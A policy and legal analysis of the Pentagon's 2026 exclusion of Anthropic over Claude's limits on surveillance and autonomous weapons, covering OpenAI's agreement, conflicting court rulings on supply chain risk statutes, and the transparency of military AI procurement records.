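The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued that the market could have settled the dispute. The Pentagon would have stopped buying Claude and signed with a company that accepted its terms, and Anthropic would have lost the business. Much of this happened, since OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon would have had to work within Anthropic's two limits while it changed suppliers, but it had already done so for almost a year.

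Government officials went beyond what an ordinary customer can do. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said the department had many other vendors. He then threatened to exclude the company from government work or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

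Schneier's answer works well for deciding who should supply the Pentagon, but it does not settle whether the government should conduct mass surveillance with AI. If nine developers refuse and a tenth agrees, the surveillance goes ahead, and Americans' protection then depends on the terms the tenth accepts.

### OpenAI's terms

The table compares the limits on Claude with OpenAI's terms, as far as OpenAI has published them.

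| | Claude through the Pentagon's platform partners | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limit in the moment | The user, under the developer's written policy | The government |
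| Technical control after delivery | None | Cloud-only, with OpenAI's own access controls and filters |

OpenAI negotiated the deal in a few days and began rewriting it almost at once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy." Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. By 2 March Altman had announced a new sentence in the agreement that forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured the company that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

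Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the new sentence. It opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws," which may make the ban only as strict as the government's own reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for unintended results. If an analyst asks ChatGPT to trace a foreign agent's contacts and the answer profiles 400 Americans, the government could call the task foreign intelligence and the profiles incidental. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the limits by changing its own policy. Outsiders cannot check how that works without the full text of the contract.

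OpenAI's filters may offer more protection than its contract wording, because they can block a request at once, while a contract dispute takes months or years. OpenAI says it can update the filters and verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, with cleared staff involved. But Hegseth's memorandum pushes the department toward models without such constraints, and Altman does not sound confident that the filters will last. He told employees that OpenAI hoped to have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

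That competitor's model, Grok, is now on GenAI.mil alongside ChatGPT, so a user can try it if ChatGPT blocks a request. Having more suppliers protects the Pentagon against a developer's refusal and therefore weakens any limit that a single developer sets.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes with similar wording. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

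| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on threats to military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
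| To what | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Ruling | California, 27 August 2026: unlawful | Washington, 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

If a company secretly builds a radio that fails in a war zone, it has subverted the radio, and both laws cover it. If a company openly sells a radio that cannot tune to certain frequencies, nobody would normally call that subversion, but the Washington court had to decide whether it could be manipulation.

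### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's evidence thin. All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation.

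The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during use. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and a week later Michael discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration. By the final stage the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern." They argued instead that a future version could be poisoned. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as the Pentagon's remaining objection.

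Lin held that this did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms in public. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered them. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

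She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. The best evidence of retaliation is Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

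Lin's point about timing is weaker. She noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. But Hegseth had already set the deadline for 27 February, so he would have acted that day even if Anthropic had refused privately.

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government no longer defended. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon could still use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

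### The Washington ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had signaled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation during the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the three-judge panel's majority in September, had questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

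Katsas relied on Anthropic's own account that it trains restrictions into Claude before the Pentagon receives a model, not on the claim that the government had dropped. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that they were irrelevant under a law concerned with what a supplier does to a product.

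The opinion leaves a gap between the contract dispute, which was over a written policy that Anthropic could not enforce on the Pentagon's copy of Claude, and the court's theory, which was about training. A future Claude might well refuse a lawful task because of its training. But the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, so they would have a good chance of finding the refusal and could decline to install the model.

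The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how the majority dealt with the other objections:

- **Less intrusive measures:** Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. The court doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion.
- **Due process:** A chance to object afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.
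- **Free speech:** The department had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and excluded it only after it refused a contract term.

The Pentagon did not give Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 requires. The majority called this harmless error because, as Anthropic later quoted it, a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This seems a poor test, because the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it becomes to excuse him for not listening. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

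Both courts can be right because the two definitions differ, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. The courts disagree much more directly about retaliation, partly because Lin also reviewed the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, which were far more hostile than the formal designation. The government had also argued in California that it feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion, whereas the Washington majority concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused those terms.

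### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson relied on the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list in a statute takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate," which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike.

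The majority is right about "any person," which plainly includes a friendly American company. The phrase "extract data," also in the list, gives the majority some support because it need not imply malice. But the majority defined "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control." Every manufacturer arranges the design of its own products, so that definition excludes hardly anyone. Henderson's reading seems better because it lets the word limit who is covered.

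On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. Its objections concern the breadth of the definition, the lack of notice, a conflict with the circuit's earlier due process cases, and the evidence of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

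The full court had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the breadth of the ruling make a rehearing more likely than usual.

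### What the ruling means for other suppliers

The National Law Review warns that ordinary commercial features could now qualify as supply chain risks. For example, a software company's ability to cut off a customer for not paying could count as a way to "deny" the government access, and its ability to send out updates could count as a way to "manipulate" the product.

OpenAI fits the definition better than Anthropic did, because its filters sit between the Pentagon and the model and it can change them while the model is in use. Google and SpaceX are probably covered too, since general-purpose chatbots are usually trained to refuse some requests. The Pentagon's current satisfaction with these companies protects them. The law still requires a finding that no milder measure would work, but this is a weak safeguard because the court accepted the convenience of cutting ties completely as a reason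 for that finding. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The direct effect on contractors is narrower. According to Mondaq (2026), the order applies only to products that a company provides or uses in performing a covered contract, and only after a contracting officer has written it into that contract. A shipbuilder could therefore stop using Claude to design a destroyer but keep using it to answer questions from commercial customers. It would need to document the separation and make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying that a bid involves no banned product. Where the same staff and software serve both kinds of work, it may be simpler to stop using Claude entirely.

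A developer that wants limits on military use now has three options, each with a drawback. It can follow OpenAI and tie those limits to existing law, which leaves interpretation to the government. It can keep firm limits and risk exclusion, or it can stay out of military systems altogether. Staying out is the safest course for a cautious company, but it works against the Pentagon's aim of having more suppliers.

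### Tillipman's argument for public law

Tillipman thinks the fight over whether the government or its suppliers should control military AI obscures a deeper problem, which is that the United States is setting rules on surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons through purchase agreements. She calls this "regulation by contract." The agreements bind only the parties that sign them. Officials and executives negotiate them without public debate and can change them quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did with theirs within days.

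Limits on use are also hard to enforce. A supplier can terminate the agreement if its terms allow, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. The government may also prevent the supplier from leaving. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. The administration is also cutting back the standard federal purchasing rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates.

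Defenders of contract limits can reply that Congress is slow and that a clause is better than nothing while it deliberates. That is true, but Tillipman objects to treating the clause as a substitute for legislation. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes also bind the government whatever a contract says, but they do not clearly settle how far the government may use a model to combine information it already holds.

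Congress would have to decide several things that the Pentagon and its suppliers are now settling between themselves:

- whether an agency may use AI to combine lawfully obtained records about Americans, and whether incidental profiles count as surveillance
- how much human control a weapon directed by a model requires, which is now largely a matter of Pentagon policy
- whether a supplier's openly stated limits can make it a supply chain risk, which Congress could rule out by confining "manipulate" to deceptive acts
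- whether the Pentagon may demand "any lawful use" from every AI supplier, or must accept some limits in exchange for more competition

The courts have to resolve the meaning of section 4713 and the dispute over retaliation. The government appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts will have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to review the dispute. Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to remove its safeguards, because Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

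## How purchases are disclosed and justified

The public knows how the Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic mainly because the company sued and Judge Lin described the department's internal memorandum in a published ruling. For most AI purchases, which don't end in court, anyone who wants to know what an agency bought and why it chose that company has to start with the notices and spending records that agencies publish.

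### An order for Palantir licenses

HigherGov's database includes, for example, a small order for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs Pentagon networks. The government describes it as "Palantir platform evaluation licenses for DISA financial operations." The order has a fixed price, is performed at Fort Meade, Maryland, and falls under the Army's 2025 enterprise agreement with Palantir. It is listed as "Not Competed" on the legal ground that the government believes only one company can provide the product.

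Anyone can add up what agencies have bought under the Army's agreement, which has a $10 billion ceiling, by searching for orders under its contract number, W519TC-25-D-0039. The first six characters identify the buying office, 25 is the fiscal year, and D marks a contract under which agencies place orders later.

However, the description names no model and does not mention AI. Even if DISA's staff use the platform to send questions to ChatGPT, nothing in the description would link the order to OpenAI. Purchases through intermediaries generally have this problem, because the public record is about the company that holds the contract.

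The legal ground is less informative than it looks. Only Palantir sells Palantir licenses, so the ground is true as soon as an agency decides it needs them. Outsiders need to know why no other product would do, and the agency should explain that in the written justification.

### What agencies have to publish

The rules depend on how the agency buys.

| Purchase | What the agency must publish | What an outsider can learn |
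|---|---|---|
| Competed contract | Usually an advance notice, a request for bids and an award notice | What the agency wanted, who won, when and for how much |
| Sole-source award | An award notice, usually an advance notice, and a written justification | Also why the agency held no competition, and sometimes which alternatives it considered |
| OTA | Nothing under the FAR, which generally does not apply | Mostly what the department or the company chooses to announce |
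| Classified purchase | No justification, if posting it would reveal sensitive needs | Often nothing beyond budget requests and company statements |

The publicity rules for ordinary contracts serve competitors more than the public. Schwabe's *Part 5* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, shows that their stated purposes include increasing competition and broadening industry participation. An award notice on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, therefore needs to include only what the agency bought, which office bought it, the contractor, the amount and the date, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

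Agencies also issue press announcements about large awards. These often add where the work will take place and which existing contract the agency used. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed making the announcements optional, which would leave journalists and rival companies with less information about these awards.

For a sole-source award, an agency has to rely on one of seven grounds. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 6 Crosswalk* shows that the current overhaul of the rules renumbers the grounds. They are:

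- only one responsible source can meet the need
- the need is unusually urgent
- the government has to keep a supplier in business for emergencies, or needs particular research or expert services
- an international agreement names the supplier
- a statute authorizes or requires the purchase
- open competition would compromise national security
- the head of the agency finds that skipping competition is in the public interest

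The contracting officer must state in a written justification which ground applies and certify that the justification is accurate and complete. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *6.305 Availability of the justification* (2026), the agency must post the justification on SAM.gov within 14 days of the award, or within 30 days if the ground is urgency, and keep it posted for at least 30 days. The agency removes the contractor's confidential business information before posting.

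Congress wrote this duty into law, according to a 2010 Federal Register notice. It should therefore survive the overhaul, which aims to remove most rules not required by statute.

An agency may keep the justification private if posting it would disclose the agency's needs and so compromise national security, but the contracting officer still has to write it. The June proposal states that an agency using the national security ground generally also has to post an advance notice, unless the notice itself would reveal sensitive information. Secrecy should therefore depend on what a document reveals, and a purchase for a classified network is not automatically secret. The Pentagon announced its eight agreements for such networks in a May 2026 press release.

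### The Army's reasons for buying Maven licenses

Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) reveals that the Army wanted to buy five months of licenses and support for the Maven Smart System from Palantir. The Army blacked out the price, the office that needed the software and the names of the competing products. Poulson put the price of what appears to be the same purchase at $13 million.

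According to the document, Palantir won a research contract in a competition in September 2020, with a ceiling of about $91.2 million, and built Maven on a platform it already owned. By 2023 the Army could not use Maven without licenses to that platform. Officials wrote that an alternative would take several years to develop and that Palantir held more than 800 patents on parts of the platform. Only Palantir could sell the licenses, because it had no authorized resellers for this kind of purchase.

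The ground for the exception was therefore genuine, but it resulted from the Army's earlier decisions. In contracting statistics, the 2020 award counts as competitive and the 2023 purchase as a justified exception, although the Army had already largely settled in 2020 who would get the 2023 work by letting the winner build on its own platform.

The document also sets out the data rights, which are often not disclosed. The government owns no rights to the code that Palantir developed under the 2020 contract. It keeps its own data and can use and share the training data, models and code that it supplied and Palantir modified. A rival bidding to replace Palantir could therefore work with the modified versions of the government's models, but would have to build its own platform.

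The section on market research is much harder to judge because the names are blacked out. Officials said they had met vendors weekly since September 2021. They found one product with potential and concluded that competing systems lacked dozens or even hundreds of data connections. Outside engineers can't check whether the comparison was fair, and a company the Army rejected might not recognize its own product in the description.

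The Army also did not have to give advance notice, because it was ordering under an agreement it had already advertised. It planned to post the justification when it asked Palantir for a proposal. By then a competitor could object but had little chance of winning the work.

### The Feinberg memo

On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg sent officials a one-page memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir." He told the department's acquisition chief and its comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026). He also told them to work with the military services to find money for April 2027 through the end of 2028.

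Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions and delivery vehicles, and that this help had already led to improvements. He did not say which products the money would buy or which budget it would come from.

If officials spend the full amount, it will come to about $1 million a day. Palantir's revenue from the US government was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $9 million a day, so spending under the memo could add roughly a tenth to that. The full amount is still much smaller than the Army agreement's ceiling.

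Feinberg also cited none of the grounds for skipping a competition. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) lists urgency, a single responsible source, critical follow-on work and national security among the reasons he could have given. Buyers did cite a reason for other Palantir purchases. ProPublica's *Palantir Platform Pilot Evaluation Term License COVID-19*, a record of a $4.5 million license from May 2020, shows that the buyer cited urgency.

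The omission doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. A deputy secretary's memo is an instruction to find money, and the contracting officer who makes an award must justify it. In The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said one could read the memo as a request for ideas, but that its omission of the legal requirement suggested officials either didn't know about it or saw no need to repeat it. The Next Web called the memo a draft, but DefenseScoop reported that Feinberg had issued it.

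An unnamed department official replied that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department sends similar ones about many companies. The official linked it to Business Operators for National Defense, a program launched in February 2026 that places private-sector executives inside the military's buying process. DefenseScoop asked for examples involving other companies, but the official gave none. The department could easily support its claim by publishing two or three of those memos.

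Officials may not have to write a new justification if they place orders under the Army's existing agreement with Palantir, because they can presumably rely on the one for that agreement. The Next Web's suggestion to wait for the written justification, which a contracting officer would have to sign before the government spends the money, may therefore be too optimistic. The public can learn little from a single order about the reasons for it, as the DISA order shows.

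Feinberg's memo fits a pattern in Palantir's sales. Federal agencies have obligated $3.2 billion to the company since 2024, about half of it through contracts awarded without competition, according to GovTribe, a contract-tracking service. Across the government, such contracts made up 14.8 percent of awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6 percent a year earlier. The GovTribe figure is a share of dollars and the government-wide figure may be a share of contracts, but the gap is wide enough that Palantir's share is probably well above average.

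Financial disclosures are the other public record relevant to the memo. Feinberg's disclosures do not list Palantir, according to ProPublica's tracker of Trump appointees. At least 100 administration officials have invested in the company, and Trump's 2025 disclosure lists a holding of at least $1 million. These investments are a good reason to want the justification in writing, though they do not show that anyone's holdings influenced the memo.

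### Ceilings and money spent

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 new federal AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. The Pentagon signed 1,319 of them, about 76 percent, and accounted for 98.9 percent of the contracts' potential value, the total of their ceilings.

The 98.9 percent figure is the Pentagon's share of what federal agencies could spend on AI, although Denford and colleagues describe it as a share of "spend." A new agreement with a $10 billion ceiling would raise the Pentagon's $90.7 billion total by 11 percent even if no one placed an order.

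The study and its two predecessors report both measures for all agencies together, so one can compare them.

| Contracts reviewed | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

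In the latest group, agencies had committed about eight cents for every dollar they were allowed to spend. That share fell partly because the first group covers more than five years, so agencies had longer to use those contracts. The rest of the fall probably reflects a change in how agencies buy, because contracts that set prices order by order now hold most of the potential value. Obligations still grew more than tenfold between the last two groups, so federal AI spending is clearly rising, but ceilings grew about twentyfold and overstate the increase.

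The study's totals also depend on its search terms. Denford and colleagues searched for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. That search would have missed the DISA order and a maintenance program that included an unrequested chatbot. It may also pick up contracts in which AI is a minor part. Since 29 September 2026, officials may write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI," so anyone who repeats the search without the new term will undercount.

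*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. None of the five sells its own frontier model, so public contract data are a better guide to the government's dependence on intermediaries and service firms than to its dependence on OpenAI or Google.

### Figures on competition

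Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) found that $97 billion in fiscal 2025 went to 7,294 companies that each received at least 90 percent of their money without competition. That was nearly a quarter of what the Army, Navy and Air Force obligated on contracts that year. The figure covers everything the three services bought on unclassified contracts, so it doesn't show how much AI was bought without competition. Because some of these companies won up to a tenth of their money in competitions, the amount awarded without competition was between $87 billion and $97 billion.

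A large share can also come from a small total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reported that Palantir won 40 percent of the Pentagon's unclassified spending through commercial solutions openings, a simplified method meant partly to attract new suppliers. That share was only $27 million, which implies a total of about $68 million. A single award from the Pentagon's AI office made up $19.6 million of Palantir's $27 million. If another company had won that award, Palantir's share would have been about 11 percent.

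When interpreting a published figure for government AI purchases, it helps to know whether it is a contract ceiling or an amount obligated, whether it counts contracts or dollars, which purchases it covers, and whether it excludes classified work. Figures for national security AI usually do exclude classified work, so published totals probably miss some of the most important purchases.

### What GAO's auditors could see

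GAO's April 2026 review went further than any outside count because its auditors could interview officials and see nonpublic documents. Between October 2024 and April 2026, they examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth, along with the 44 contracts and agreements behind them, which agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the acquisitions for variety, taking four each from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three from the Department of Veterans Affairs and two from GSA.

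Choosing cases was also harder at the Pentagon. Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, so the auditors could start with those and with news reports. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish one, so the auditors worked with its officials to go through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Public records don't show what share of the Pentagon's AI work those four acquisitions represent, or how many activities there are now.

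GAO warned that OTAs carry a risk of "reduced accountability and transparency" compared with ordinary contracts. For example, an OTA may omit the standard clauses that help the government oversee a contractor's costs. The public usually can't see which protections officials negotiated.

The sample ended in February 2025, five months before the Pentagon signed its four OTAs with frontier developers, and GAO looked at those agreements in less depth. Its warning about OTAs is based on earlier cases, so it is a reason to examine the four agreements closely but not evidence that something is wrong with them.

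GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Staff never wrote down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Officials told GAO that their policies did not require such records.

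Managers of the Pentagon's Maven program learned from their early contracts and began testing several vendors with small awards before committing to a large one. But staff on another program would have to know whom to ask about these lessons. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendation to collect them, and they would go into a shared repository run by GSA. The repository would help government buyers most, and outsiders would benefit only if GSA published some of it.

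### Waivers under NSPM-11

NSPM-11's waivers are even less visible to the public. Where national security requires it, a waiver lets an agency keep, for up to one year, a supplier it would otherwise have to drop. The White House lists urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence among the possible reasons.

The agency head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. The reports go to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security affairs. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or any public notice. Its classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, may contain further rules.

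The National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model is the best-known case that a waiver might cover. Breaking Defense wrote that the waiver rule could allow it. Nobody outside the government can confirm whether the agency received a waiver, when it would expire or whether other agencies have one.

Waivers for banned suppliers face a weaker check than sole-source awards. An agency that skips a competition normally has to explain why to the public, including the companies it passed over, within weeks, but it can keep using a banned supplier by explaining itself only to the president's staff. A waiver is still unusually good evidence of dependence, because the agency has to decide that it needs a supplier the government otherwise wants to avoid. Publishing the number of waivers each year, without names or missions, would show whether that dependence is growing.

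### Company posts, leaks and lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI suppliers came from outside the procurement notices.

| What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|
| The wording of some limits in OpenAI's agreement | OpenAI published excerpts |
| The policy governing Claude on Palantir's platform | Anthropic's lawsuit |
| The order to remove Claude within 180 days | News reports of an internal memo |
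| The $243.9 million for Palantir | News reports of an internal memo |
| The Navy's cost of leaving Microsoft, about $80 million | GAO's ruling on a competitor's protest |
| Redacted text of the four agreements of July 2025 | A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act |

The disclosure in the last row came from a lawsuit that The Intercept, a news site, brought with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the site obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat. The documents came out in September 2026, 14 months after the Pentagon announced the deals and six months after its break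 with Anthropic. That was too late for the contracts to inform the public argument over whether Anthropic should accept the Pentagon's terms.

Even these papers left a basic fact in doubt. One was an amended OpenAI agreement in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates," meaning models that would rarely turn down a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, recounts what happened next:

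1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received carried a draft label.
2. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version.
3. The Intercept contacted OpenAI, which said the document was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the clause.
4. Hours after confirming the document, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it.

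A Pentagon representative later said that the phrase appears in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. That may well be true, since OpenAI had advertised its safety filters and so had good reason to refuse the clause. If so, the government produced the wrong document in response to a court-supervised request and then vouched for it. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the full signed contract, but it has not done so. The episode at least shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which fits Hegseth's January memorandum.

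Congress has been another source of information about purchases, but a new executive order may make it less useful. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, requires contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their agency when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) notes that a company that fails to comply could lose its contracts or be barred from new ones.

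The administration says the order protects confidential discussions and avoids duplicate legal work. The order doesn't cancel Congress's power to issue subpoenas, so a company such as Palantir could face penalties from either Congress or the administration. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports that law firms are also concerned that the order sets no deadline for the White House to review a request and doesn't make clear whether it covers requests from GAO. If it does, GAO could have more trouble getting documents for a future review of the frontier developers' agreements.

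Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so the order will probably be tested early. It does not cover letters to the Pentagon itself, like Warren's in July.

### Secrecy, speed and accountability

Agencies have good reason to keep some of this information secret, since knowing which models and suppliers a command relies on would help an attacker. Companies also have a fair claim to protect their prices and designs. But neither reason justifies withholding from the public the total amount each supplier receives or the number of waivers an agency has granted.

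The need to buy quickly is a better reason to write fewer documents than to publish fewer. An agency posts a sole-source justification after the award, so posting it doesn't delay the purchase, but writing it and doing the market research behind it take time. For a model that a competitor may overtake in a few months, a long market study would be out of date before the agency signed. A two-page justification for a short contract would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the agency wrote a new one before renewing the contract.

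The current rules mostly tell outsiders who received a contract. To judge dependence, they would need to know what would happen if the supplier left. Five disclosures would go a long way:

1. **Money obligated to each model developer every year**, including an estimate of what it earns through intermediaries and cloud companies. This would show OpenAI's and Google's real share, which contract records now largely hide.
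2. **Each model's share of use on GenAI.mil and, as rough percentages, on the classified networks.** These shares would let anyone calculate the effective number of suppliers.
3. **The estimated time and cost of replacing each major platform.** The Navy published such an estimate of the time for its Microsoft cloud, so it is hard to argue that the figure is always too sensitive.
4. **Who holds the rights to data, labels and code**, as in the Army's Maven justification.
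5. **The number of waivers and exemptions in force**, under NSPM-11 and under the order to remove Claude.

Publishing the rules on how AI models may be used would help Congress decide what the law should say, but it would reveal less about the government's dependence on suppliers. Officials could reasonably refuse to publish wording that shows an adversary what a system will not do.

The second item carries the greatest security risk and is probably the most informative. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by publishing the classified figures a year late and combining them across all commands. An adversary would learn little of use, because the best model changes every month or so, according to Michael. Congress could still see whether nearly all the work was going to one supplier.
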